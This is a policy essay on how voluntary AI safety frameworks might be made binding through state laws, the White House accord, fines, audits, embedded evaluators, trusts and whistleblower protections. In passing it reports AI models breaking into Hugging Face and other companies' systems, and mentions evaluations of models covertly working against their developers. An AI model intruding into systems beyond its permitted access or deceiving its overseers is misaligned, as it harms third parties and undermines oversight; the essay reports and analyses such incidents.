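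Rivals responded more favourably than they had in June. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces a reply from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who agreed that pacing was needed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. By 16 November, OpenAI had begun work with four outside organisations, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Musk also responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf, however, objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

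One company took a step alone and another followed. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, and a company that matches a small sacrifice may not match a large one. On pacing itself, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports collective action by companies together with government intervention, and promises concrete proposals "soon".

| Proposal | What US rivals would have to do | What it would mean for China |
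|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Stop under the same conditions and let others check | Chinese developers at or near the frontier would have to do the same |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Undergo federal evaluation and publish their response to it | No duty to slow down; stronger US controls on chip exports |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Admit evaluators, then accept common standards and limits on the rate of progress | Its government would have to agree to coordinate, in a way others could verify |

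How much the world needs China's cooperation depends on how long a slowdown has to last. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China. On either view, Anthropic's trial wait of 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones adds very little time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach dangerous levels. Six waits of 14 days would total at most 84 days, while six of the 60 to 90 day waits that Amodei wants the law to require would total 12 to 18 months.

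Amodei wants the United States to seek an understanding with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. The controls could make an agreement easier or harder to reach. A Chinese developer that stopped at the same time as its US rivals would remain behind them, so mutual restraint might be worth only 1.5 to it instead of 3. If relaxing alone were worth 2, the developer would relax its limits even in the stag hunt, but it would keep them if a chip shortage cut that value to 1. Chinese leaders might also see the controls as proof that the United States wanted a permanent lead, however, and conclude that an agreement was worth even less than 1.5.

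## Do laws and government agreements make voluntary limits binding?

Two rival companies that would otherwise both relax their safety limits may both keep them if either would be penalized for relaxing alone. Companies cannot easily fine one another, but a government can threaten all of them with penalties. California, New York and the European Union have each tried something like this, building on frameworks that companies had already written. Their rules require each company to follow its own safety framework but let the company decide most of what it contains.

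### What each law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duties apply only to those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each of these must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. They include how it sets thresholds, what safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, how it protects model weights, and how it manages the risks of using a model internally.

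The words "comply with" turn a voluntary limit into a legal duty. A company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It may not make materially misleading statements about whether it has followed its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

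SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they tell the state's Attorney General that their company has broken the law. This could matter more than the reporting rules, because these employees may know that the safeguards are late long before anyone outside the company does. An engineer on another team who noticed the same delay would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

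The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this, including the size of the companies and models it covers. It is somewhat stricter in that companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject and report incidents within 72 hours. They also need a current disclosure statement on file with a new state office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The office can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), so the requirements could become more specific after the law takes effect.

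Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but a company that declines must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's binding requirements for models with "systemic risk". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* illustrates what signing involves. OpenAI undertakes to consider every six months whether its safety report on its most capable models needs updating, and to draw up a corrective plan if it finds that it has not followed the Code. The public sees only a summary of the framework OpenAI keeps for the EU.

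| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to follow a framework | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 calculations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Companies that sign the Code and offer models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 calculations |
| What they publish | The framework, and a risk summary with each new model | The same, with more detail in the framework | In OpenAI's case, a summary of the framework |
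| How they may change it | Freely, if they publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days | The same | OpenAI promises to publish material changes and its reasons within 30 days |
| Who enforces it | California's Attorney General | New York's Attorney General | The European Commission |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
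| Position in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |

### A company can write less

A company can be held to its written framework, but it decides how much to commit to. SB 53 requires a company to explain how it defines a dangerous capability but accepts any definition, and it does not set a level of risk at which the company must hold back a model. A company can also loosen its framework without outside approval. It must publish the new wording and a justification within 30 days of the change, so it could apparently loosen a rule, release a model under the new version and publish the wording weeks later.

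Anthropic used this freedom before the law took effect. Gallagher writes that the company endorsed SB 53 and then, just before 2026, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, which sets out levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic kept the Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained much more detailed promises, as a voluntary policy. The pause commitment it dropped two months later was therefore in a document it had not offered as its legal framework.

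OpenAI did much the same in May 2026, when it named its Frontier Governance Framework as the document that counts under California's SB 53. In February, the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of violating that law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that a different document, its Preparedness Framework, seemed to require. OpenAI disputed this. The accusation may have had nothing to do with the new framework, since OpenAI also needed a document for the EU, but the new framework has no equivalent of the clause that caused the dispute.

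| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of disaster covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage |
| Models at the highest level of hacking ability | Need sufficient safeguards during development; OpenAI promised to halt until it had specified them | May not be deployed while the remaining risk is above "acceptable levels" |
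| Internal use of a model at the second-highest level | Needs safeguards against misalignment, though OpenAI disputes when | Has no specific requirement |
| Manipulation of people | OpenAI no longer tracks it | Included, but OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" |
| Rivals with weaker safeguards | A competitor clause lets OpenAI lower its own | No competitor clause |

The legal document is stronger than OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework in some respects. It covers smaller disasters and restores a risk that OpenAI had removed from the framework. The two documents define the most dangerous hacking and biological abilities in almost the same way, but they differ in how OpenAI must respond when a model reaches them. Under the legal document, OpenAI will apply "appropriate" safeguards and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using what it calls a holistic judgment of all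 the evidence. Because the document sets no fixed level of safeguards, OpenAI has little need for a competitor clause that would let it lower them.

Even OpenAI's cautious habits are difficult to enforce. The company writes that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that it was, but this only describes what it did in the past. If it were less cautious with the next model, an Attorney General would struggle to show that it had broken a promise.

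OpenAI (2026) says it keeps two documents because the Preparedness Framework covers its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go further than the law requires, while the legal document applies the relevant parts to specific obligations. OpenAI adds in the governance framework that the voluntary Preparedness Framework is also meant to advance the science of managing these risks. It therefore uses different definitions and does not depend on a legal compute threshold.

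This is a reasonable argument, and it would apply to Anthropic too. A company trying out an ambitious rule will sometimes fail to meet it, and may not try at all if each failure is an offence. Stelling and colleagues distinguished frameworks that help a company learn from those that let outsiders hold it to account, and a company could use a separate document for each purpose. But the promises people cared about, such as stopping until safeguards are ready, have ended up in the document that the company can break without a legal penalty. Gallagher sees Anthropic's choice as a way to minimise its commitments, and expects the rest of the industry to follow.

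### What a breach costs

Gallagher points out that $1 million is very little to a company like Anthropic, whose annual revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion in early 2026. At that rate, it would take in $1 million in about 26 minutes.

It is fairer to compare California's maximum fine for one violation with what a company would lose by delaying a model, which is only part of its revenue during the delay. Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would have to wait six weeks for its safeguards, and the wait would cost it 5% of its revenue over that time. It would lose about $115 million of the roughly $2.3 billion it earns in six weeks. The maximum fine is less than 1% of that loss. In the version of the worked example where the company bears none of the harm, relaxing the rule was worth 1.6. On the same scale, the fine would be about 0.014.

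The 5% is a guess, and lost revenue overstates lost profit because running a model for customers is expensive. But even a loss a tenth as large would exceed one maximum fine. Either state's Attorney General could try to prove many violations at once, but matching the loss in the example would take 115 maximum fines in California, or 39 in New York, where the maximum rises to $3 million after the first violation. Neither law specifies whether one unsafe release counts as a single violation or several.

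European fines are large enough to affect whether a company waits. The maximum, 3% of revenue, would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. If waiting would lose that company $115 million, it would do better to wait if it thought that not waiting carried more than about a 19% chance of the maximum fine. It is unclear whether companies consider such a fine that likely, since the maximum is meant for serious cases and the Commission has had the power to fine them only since August 2026.

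But if a $1 million fine is too small to make a company keep a promise, it is also too small to make a company afraid of writing one, so it doesn't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI both prepared separate legal documents. They probably worry more about the other consequences of a state lawsuit, such as having to hand over internal messages and being known to customers as a company that broke a safety law. The companies' care in limiting what they are legally bound to do is one sign that a legal duty may have more force than the fine alone would give it.

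In the economic model, a penalty works only if the rescuer cannot waive it. An AI company can't waive a fine from California, but it can rewrite its framework beforehand so that there is no breach to punish. Raising the fine to $1 billion would make a company much less likely to break its framework, but would also give it a much stronger reason to remove demanding promises. To prevent this, a law would have to require the framework to include some minimum content or make it harder to weaken.

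Penalties for breaking a framework also depend on one official in each state. Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's fine, and New York's law gives private parties no right to sue, so a watchdog such as the Midas Project can complain but cannot seek the penalties. Employees covered by SB 53's whistleblower rules can sue, but only over a breach of those rules. Neither law lets the state stop a release. Other laws still apply to any damage. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, brought partly under an older California law on computer fraud.

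### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should have:

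1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

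The accord set no deadlines at first. The White House published some on 3 December, after the companies met a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

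A company that misses a date faces no stated penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. When Trump named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the measures as a start.

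The deadlines are easier to check than most safety frameworks, because anybody can see whether a company has hired an auditor by a certain day. A company that missed one would stand out among the six and have to explain itself to a president who can make trouble for it. But these steps are a small burden compared with holding back a model, so a company could meet every deadline and still be unwilling to pause. The accord sets no level of danger at which a company must hold back a model. The minimum standards due in January are also internal, so each company decides what its auditor will check it against.

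The voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023 are a rough guide to compliance with the new accord. Wang and colleagues found public evidence for only about half of what those companies had promised. The companies did worst on securing model weights, which is expensive and hard for outsiders to see. Compliance with the new accord will probably be good on the visible steps and much less certain on the controls themselves.

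### Are governments rescuers too?

A government that badly wants AI companies to succeed may be reluctant to enforce limits on them. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) calls it a "national security imperative" for the United States to keep unchallenged technological dominance. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms offered to the companies in September as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

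The US government depends as a customer on the firms it might rescue, though it does not own them as Kornai's socialist states owned theirs. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) praises agreements with eight companies to put their AI on the military's classified networks. Once the armed forces rely on a company's models, delaying the next one harms national defence as well as the company. In the economic model, this increases what others gain from a rescue and so makes a halt harder to sustain.

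The dispute over Anthropic's military restrictions shows how this interest can turn into pressure. The White House generally favours deregulation, but it was willing to act against the company when it refused to remove protections from its technology (The National, 2026).

SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. For example, a company might promise in its framework to hold back a model until certain safeguards were in place, then sign a contract to deliver the model to the military by a fixed date. If the safeguards were late, the company might argue that the contract excused it from following its framework. The law also excludes lawful federal activity from the catastrophic risks it covers.

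Congress could remove the state duties, since federal law can override SB 53. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one such proposal from June, which a safety group thought did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to Gallagher, the White House's March recommendations would have overridden state laws without adding federal requirements for frameworks or independent checks. None of this had become law by early December, but a company deciding how much to spend on compliance in 2027 has to consider whether the duties will still exist.

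One reason to value state enforcement, even when the fines are small, is that a company then has to persuade both the federal government and the states not to enforce the rules. Dewatripont and Maskin showed that a rescue is harder to arrange when it requires the agreement of a second party with different interests. The attorneys general of California and New York answer to state voters and don't need the next model for a military. But California might still hesitate to punish the companies responsible for its lead in AI, which the legislature praises at the start of SB 53.

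Governments sometimes favor limits over speed. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that in September senators were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Whether the bill would make limits harder to relax depends on who holds the power to block models. An official with that power could stop a release that no state can stop now. But if the official worked for an administration that wanted the model, the bill would have replaced a weak enforcer with a powerful one that companies expected to be lenient. Duball reports that Trump opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse.

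Competition with China also gives the US government a motive to excuse a leading company, since a pause might let a Chinese developer catch up. But it gives the two governments a shared interest in avoiding accidents as well. Amodei welcomes a hotline that the White House has arranged with China for reporting AI incidents. It could help each side tell an accident from an attack, though it doesn't restrain anyone.

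### What a stronger law might contain

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei gave what he called an early outline of a federal law built on five principles: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on self-improving AI, and control over the pace of frontier development. The first three would mostly give outsiders better information about what companies do, while the other two would restrict the companies directly, regardless of their own frameworks.

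The speed limit is the most concrete proposal. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it in research to make later models more capable. Anthropic's own trial lasts 14 days, and the company can end it at any time. A company could not shorten a legal wait by rewriting its policy. It would also know that its American rivals had to wait, which would remove much of the reason to relax its limits alone.

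The wait would cost a company less than a ban on release, because it could keep selling the new model. But if 90 days of faster research were worth $500 million to the company, a fine on the scale of SB 53's would not stop it from ignoring the wait. Inspectors would also find it harder to detect what researchers do inside the company than to notice a public release. Enforcing the wait would therefore require much larger penalties, and probably the embedded evaluators that Amodei also proposes. Rivals might object that an equal wait for everyone would preserve the current ranking, with Anthropic at or near the front.

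Lawmakers can write a fixed waiting period into a statute without knowing much about AI, but a danger threshold is much harder for them to write. Gallagher quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks it is arguably a strength of SB 53 that it prescribes so little, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. He thinks technologists should take the lead. The companies' own history supports his view. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all abandoned compute triggers within about three years of writing them, partly because new methods had made training compute a poor guide to a model's abilities. If a legislature had put those triggers into law in 2023, it might still be debating how to replace them.

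Gallagher concedes that legislators should probably not write technical standards, but does not think this means the companies should. Another option is the arrangement used in American accounting, where an expert non-profit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules for company accounts and a federal regulator oversees it. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a version for AI in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

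Such a body could update a threshold within months and would have no model of its own to release. It might still become lenient if companies could choose among competing regulators, since each regulator would want their business. To prevent this, the government would have to be willing to revoke the licence of a regulator that was too lenient, even when the regulator's client was a company the government was counting on to stay ahead of China.

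## What else would make a limit expensive to relax?

A government can promise to stop rescuing failing firms and still have the same reasons to rescue them. Maskin and Xu trace these rescues in planned economies to a single bank that holds all the capital and gains more by finishing a bad project than by abandoning it. Giving up central planning or making state firms compete would not change the bank's choice. In their model, rescues stop only when a reform changes who holds the money or what they gain by paying it out. One such reform is to divide the capital among several lenders. A lender that could afford a second payment may then still refuse, because too much of its money would be tied up in one project.

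An AI company's chief executive also changes no incentives by declaring that the latest safety framework is the one that will hold. To strengthen a limit, an institution has to give itself more to lose by relaxing it, or require the consent of someone who gains nothing from the release.

### Attempts to end rescues elsewhere

The best evidence that hardening works comes from firms in post-socialist countries. In 2002 the economists Simeon Djankov and Peter Murrell reviewed 31 studies of what happened when governments there hardened firms' budgets, for example by cutting subsidies. On balance, firms with harder budgets restructured more. But governments did not choose at random which firms to cut off and may have started with those most likely to cope.

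The European Union's deficit rules included fines, but the governments that had to impose them might later face fines themselves. Countries using the euro agreed to keep their deficits below 3% of national income or face a procedure that could end in fines. By 2003 France and Germany had exceeded the limit two years in a row, and the European Commission asked the member states' finance ministers to move them a step closer to fines. That November the ministers put the procedure on hold, and in 2005 governments rewrote the rules to allow more exceptions.

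In 2011 the EU reversed the default, so that a fine on a euro country would take effect unless a large majority of ministers voted against it. In 2016, after Spain and Portugal missed their budget targets, the Commission itself proposed fines of zero, and the ministers agreed. The reform had made it harder for ministers to excuse a breach, but the Commission could still do so.

Bank rescues are unusual because economists can estimate what people expect. Investors lend more cheaply to a bank if they think a government will save it. The International Monetary Fund used this discount to estimate that expected rescues were worth $15 billion to $70 billion to the most important US banks in 2011–12, and up to $300 billion to those in the euro area. After the 2008 crisis, governments made large banks issue debt that would absorb losses before taxpayers did, and the US Congress stopped the Federal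 Reserve from lending to individual failing firms. Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu later found that investors thought a rescue of the largest US banks was much less likely than before, and charged those banks more to borrow.

The change was only partial. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the US authorities did not rescue its shareholders, but they protected every depositor, including those with far more than the insured maximum of $250,000. The authorities allowed losses they had prepared for in advance, but prevented those they feared would cause a panic.

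### Outside audits

OpenAI, Google and xAI each decided for themselves that a rule did not apply to a particular model, and their critics had to argue from published documents. An auditor could see the internal ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outsiders verify companies' safety and security claims using deep, secure access to non-public information. The audits would cover a company's products, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. Auditors need to see those decisions because a company often softens a limit when it interprets a test, and the test result alone won't reveal that.

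They describe four levels of assurance. They recommend the lowest as a baseline for frontier AI and the next as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top two levels still need technical work. They warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise, especially if the number of auditors has to grow quickly.

An incident at Anthropic shows what companies can miss without outside checks. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records. It found that its models had broken into three other companies months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Nobody had noticed at the time. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that the public knows about these break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them. They support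 the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would license independent bodies to judge whether companies' frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. (Hadfield has long argued for licensed private regulators, so this is an advocate's case.)

An audit can lose much of its benefit if the company chooses and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired the firms that measured their pollution. These auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution.

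Under the White House accord, each AI company hires its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did. AI auditors may be more honest, since they have reputations to protect and the public is watching. Still, the Gujarat experiment suggests that who pays an auditor matters at least as much as what the auditor can see. The result is also encouraging, because the plants changed their behaviour once auditors measured honestly, even though the researchers had not raised the fines for pollution.

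### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work within a company, usually for weeks or months, with access to its internal models and records. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release comes too late. A model may do harm while only the company's staff are using it, and the risk depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures. Evaluators who arrive early could also see safeguards falling behind schedule, long before there is a breach to report.

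Anthropic began giving METR this kind of access in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in or depend on the company they assess. METR is funded by donations, although AI companies also give it free access to their models.

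In its first findings, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic broadly agreed. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling in AI progress, and an outside body has now measured something close to that, though METR's estimate covers only some kinds of task.

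However, outsiders cannot check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes its absence more serious.

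In November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. On 4 December White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not share the unredacted report even with the committee, because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. The concern about speeding up other developers is serious, since publishing a method for faster AI research might make the race worse. But a company could give the same reason for hiding evidence that it had crossed a threshold.

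Redaction had mattered less earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

On 12 September Sam Altman had promised the same "employee-like access" at OpenAI, which announced its first agreements nine weeks later. The table shows the work at both companies.

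| Evaluator and company | Subject | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Anthropic can redact any non-public information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
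| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

This is less than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its six weeks of access are "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

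Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. But he adds that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. A promise meant to help outsiders check OpenAI's other promises had weakened within nine weeks, although OpenAI may yet widen the access.

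Some of the terms make it harder for OpenAI to hide unfavourable findings or block an inquiry without the public knowing. Transluce takes no payment, and it will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, a group of OpenAI Foundation directors. Under the terms that Mowshowitz reproduces, OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to publicly explain limits on an inquiry as essential to the agreement.

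These evaluators make a breach more visible, but somebody else has to penalise it. None of them can stop a release, and a company can decline to renew their access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedding "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in a company's decisions.

### Boards and trusts

Giving a second body a veto makes a limit harder to relax, just as a second lender makes a rescue harder to arrange. Suppose a company's executives would excuse 80% of breaches. If they need a trust's consent, and the trust agrees to half of their requests, softness falls from 0.8 to 0.4. That is still twice the level at which the manager in the worked example went ahead. To bring softness below 0.2, the trust would have to refuse more than three-quarters of the requests. The veto makes no difference if the trust always agrees with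 the executives.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has some of the independence this requires. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Anthropic designed the Trust to elect a majority of the board eventually, so it could replace directors who relaxed limits too readily. But the Trust was slow to use this power at first, and in 2024 it had chosen only one director, although it was entitled to choose more. Anthropic also included a failsafe in 2023 that let a large enough majority of investors change the arrangement.

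The most important test came when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, a change that did not need the Trust's consent. The Trust has gained some power since, but it does not appear to have blocked a release or a rule change. That could mean it is too weak, it agreed with the company, or executives dropped plans they expected it to oppose.

OpenAI's board used a much stronger power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid with it. Nearly all employees threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. This shows that a board's legal authority may fail if staff and investors both oppose its decision, although the dispute was not about a safety threshold. A trust that blocked a valuable release could face the same threat, since employees who own shares would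 lose money.

A narrower power might be more likely to survive. Staff and investors would give up less if a trust could only delay a release for three months, or require an outside review first, than if it could dismiss a chief executive. In 2024, OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee the authority to delay a launch until safety concerns were resolved. If the committee used this power routinely, each use would seem less like a crisis.

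### Notice before a rule changes

Companies usually relax a limit to avoid waiting for safeguards. They would gain less from doing so if a looser rule took effect only after a notice period. If the safeguards need another three months and loosening the limit requires six months' notice, a company gains nothing by changing the rule, because the safeguards will be ready first. If the safeguards are two years away, changing the rule still saves 18 months. A notice period therefore protects a limit much better when the wait for safeguards is short than when it is long, as in the pause that Anthropic feared.

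Critics could examine the company's reasons during the notice period, before the decision was final. Currently they tend to get those reasons afterwards, as California's law allows. Publishing them early would also help a company with a good case, since nobody could accuse it of rewriting the rule for a launch the following week.

A company could still abolish the notice period itself. To guard against this, it would have to apply the same notice to that change, or put the requirement in its charter or in a contract with someone who would enforce it. There is little direct evidence about how well this works for AI limits. Karnofsky's year-long effort to rewrite Anthropic's policy suggests that a slow process may prevent hasty changes but does not stop a determined company.

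### Money at stake

A company could also deposit money that it would lose if it broke its limit. The deposit would have to be large enough that the company's expected loss from breaking the limit exceeded its expected gain. The company in the earlier example would lose $115 million by waiting six weeks for safeguards. If there were an even chance that an arbiter would find a breach, the deposit would have to be more than $230 million to change its decision.

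Who receives the money matters. A friendly foundation might return it, just as a bank and an entrepreneur can agree to cancel a promise that no longer suits them. A charity that badly wanted the money, or even a rival company, would have no reason to be lenient. Such a recipient could gain by alleging breaches that never happened, so a separate arbiter should decide whether a breach occurred. The contract should also hold the company to one version of the framework for a set period. Otherwise, the company could loosen the text before doing what it had prohibited.

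No AI company appears to have tried this. Deposits do affect individuals who worry about their own future weakness. In a Philippine experiment by Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, smokers could put savings into an account that they would forfeit to charity if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% of the smokers offered the account accepted, but the offered group as a whole was about three percentage points more likely to pass the test than smokers who were not offered it. Forfeits seem to help people who accept them. Because most people decline, a company that volunteered would give outsiders useful information about how likely it thought it was to keep its limit.

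An insurer could impose a cost more gradually, by charging a company more for weak safeguards or refusing to cover losses caused by a breach of its framework. The premium would also put a price on the company's risk, somewhat as borrowing costs do for banks. Freedman and Hadfield explain that such a market is hard to create now because insurers have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic risk. Embedded evaluators and auditors could eventually provide one.

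Insurance that covered every loss would give a company less reason to be careful. No ordinary policy would cover the worst catastrophes, so the company would still ignore much of the possible harm. An insurer might also overlook a breach to keep a valuable client.

Customers could write a company's limits into their contracts and reserve the right to leave or claim a refund after a breach. A bank has good reason to demand protection against hacking, which would harm it directly, but less reason to insist on safeguards against biological weapons, because it would bear only a tiny part of that harm. The bank may also be waiting for the next model and not want a limit to delay it. Customers can also push a company to relax its limits, as in the Pentagon dispute, where the customer punished Anthropic for keeping its restrictions.

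### Staff who report a breach

Employees are often the first to know that a company is about to exempt itself from a limit. They can punish it by leaving, and candidates can refuse to join. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's thousands of recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became more interested in the same practice when candidates told them it was the reason. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but if he is right, a company that drops a limit becomes less appealing to people it wants to hire.

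Reporting a breach is riskier for an employee than leaving. In May 2024, after public criticism, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take away their shares or enforce agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to protect staff from retaliation if they raise concerns in good faith. Employees can use an anonymous line, and OpenAI acknowledges their right to report to government agencies, including California's Attorney General. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, compared companies' policies and considered OpenAI's the most comprehensive published by any frontier company. Anthropic had published a policy on reporting breaches of its scaling policy, while xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published no whistleblowing policy.

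In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

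Korbak reported being told that the firing was over communications with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak responded that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they acted within the working norms of the time. They add that if normal conduct can suddenly become grounds for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what could get them fired.

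Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule about information while sincerely doing safety work, and a company that admits outside evaluators needs rules about what its staff may share. Without the details, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI applied an existing rule or tightened one after the fact. But OpenAI wrote the rule, investigated the breach and decided the punishment, so its promise not to retaliate depends on how OpenAI itself interprets it, much as its safety thresholds do.

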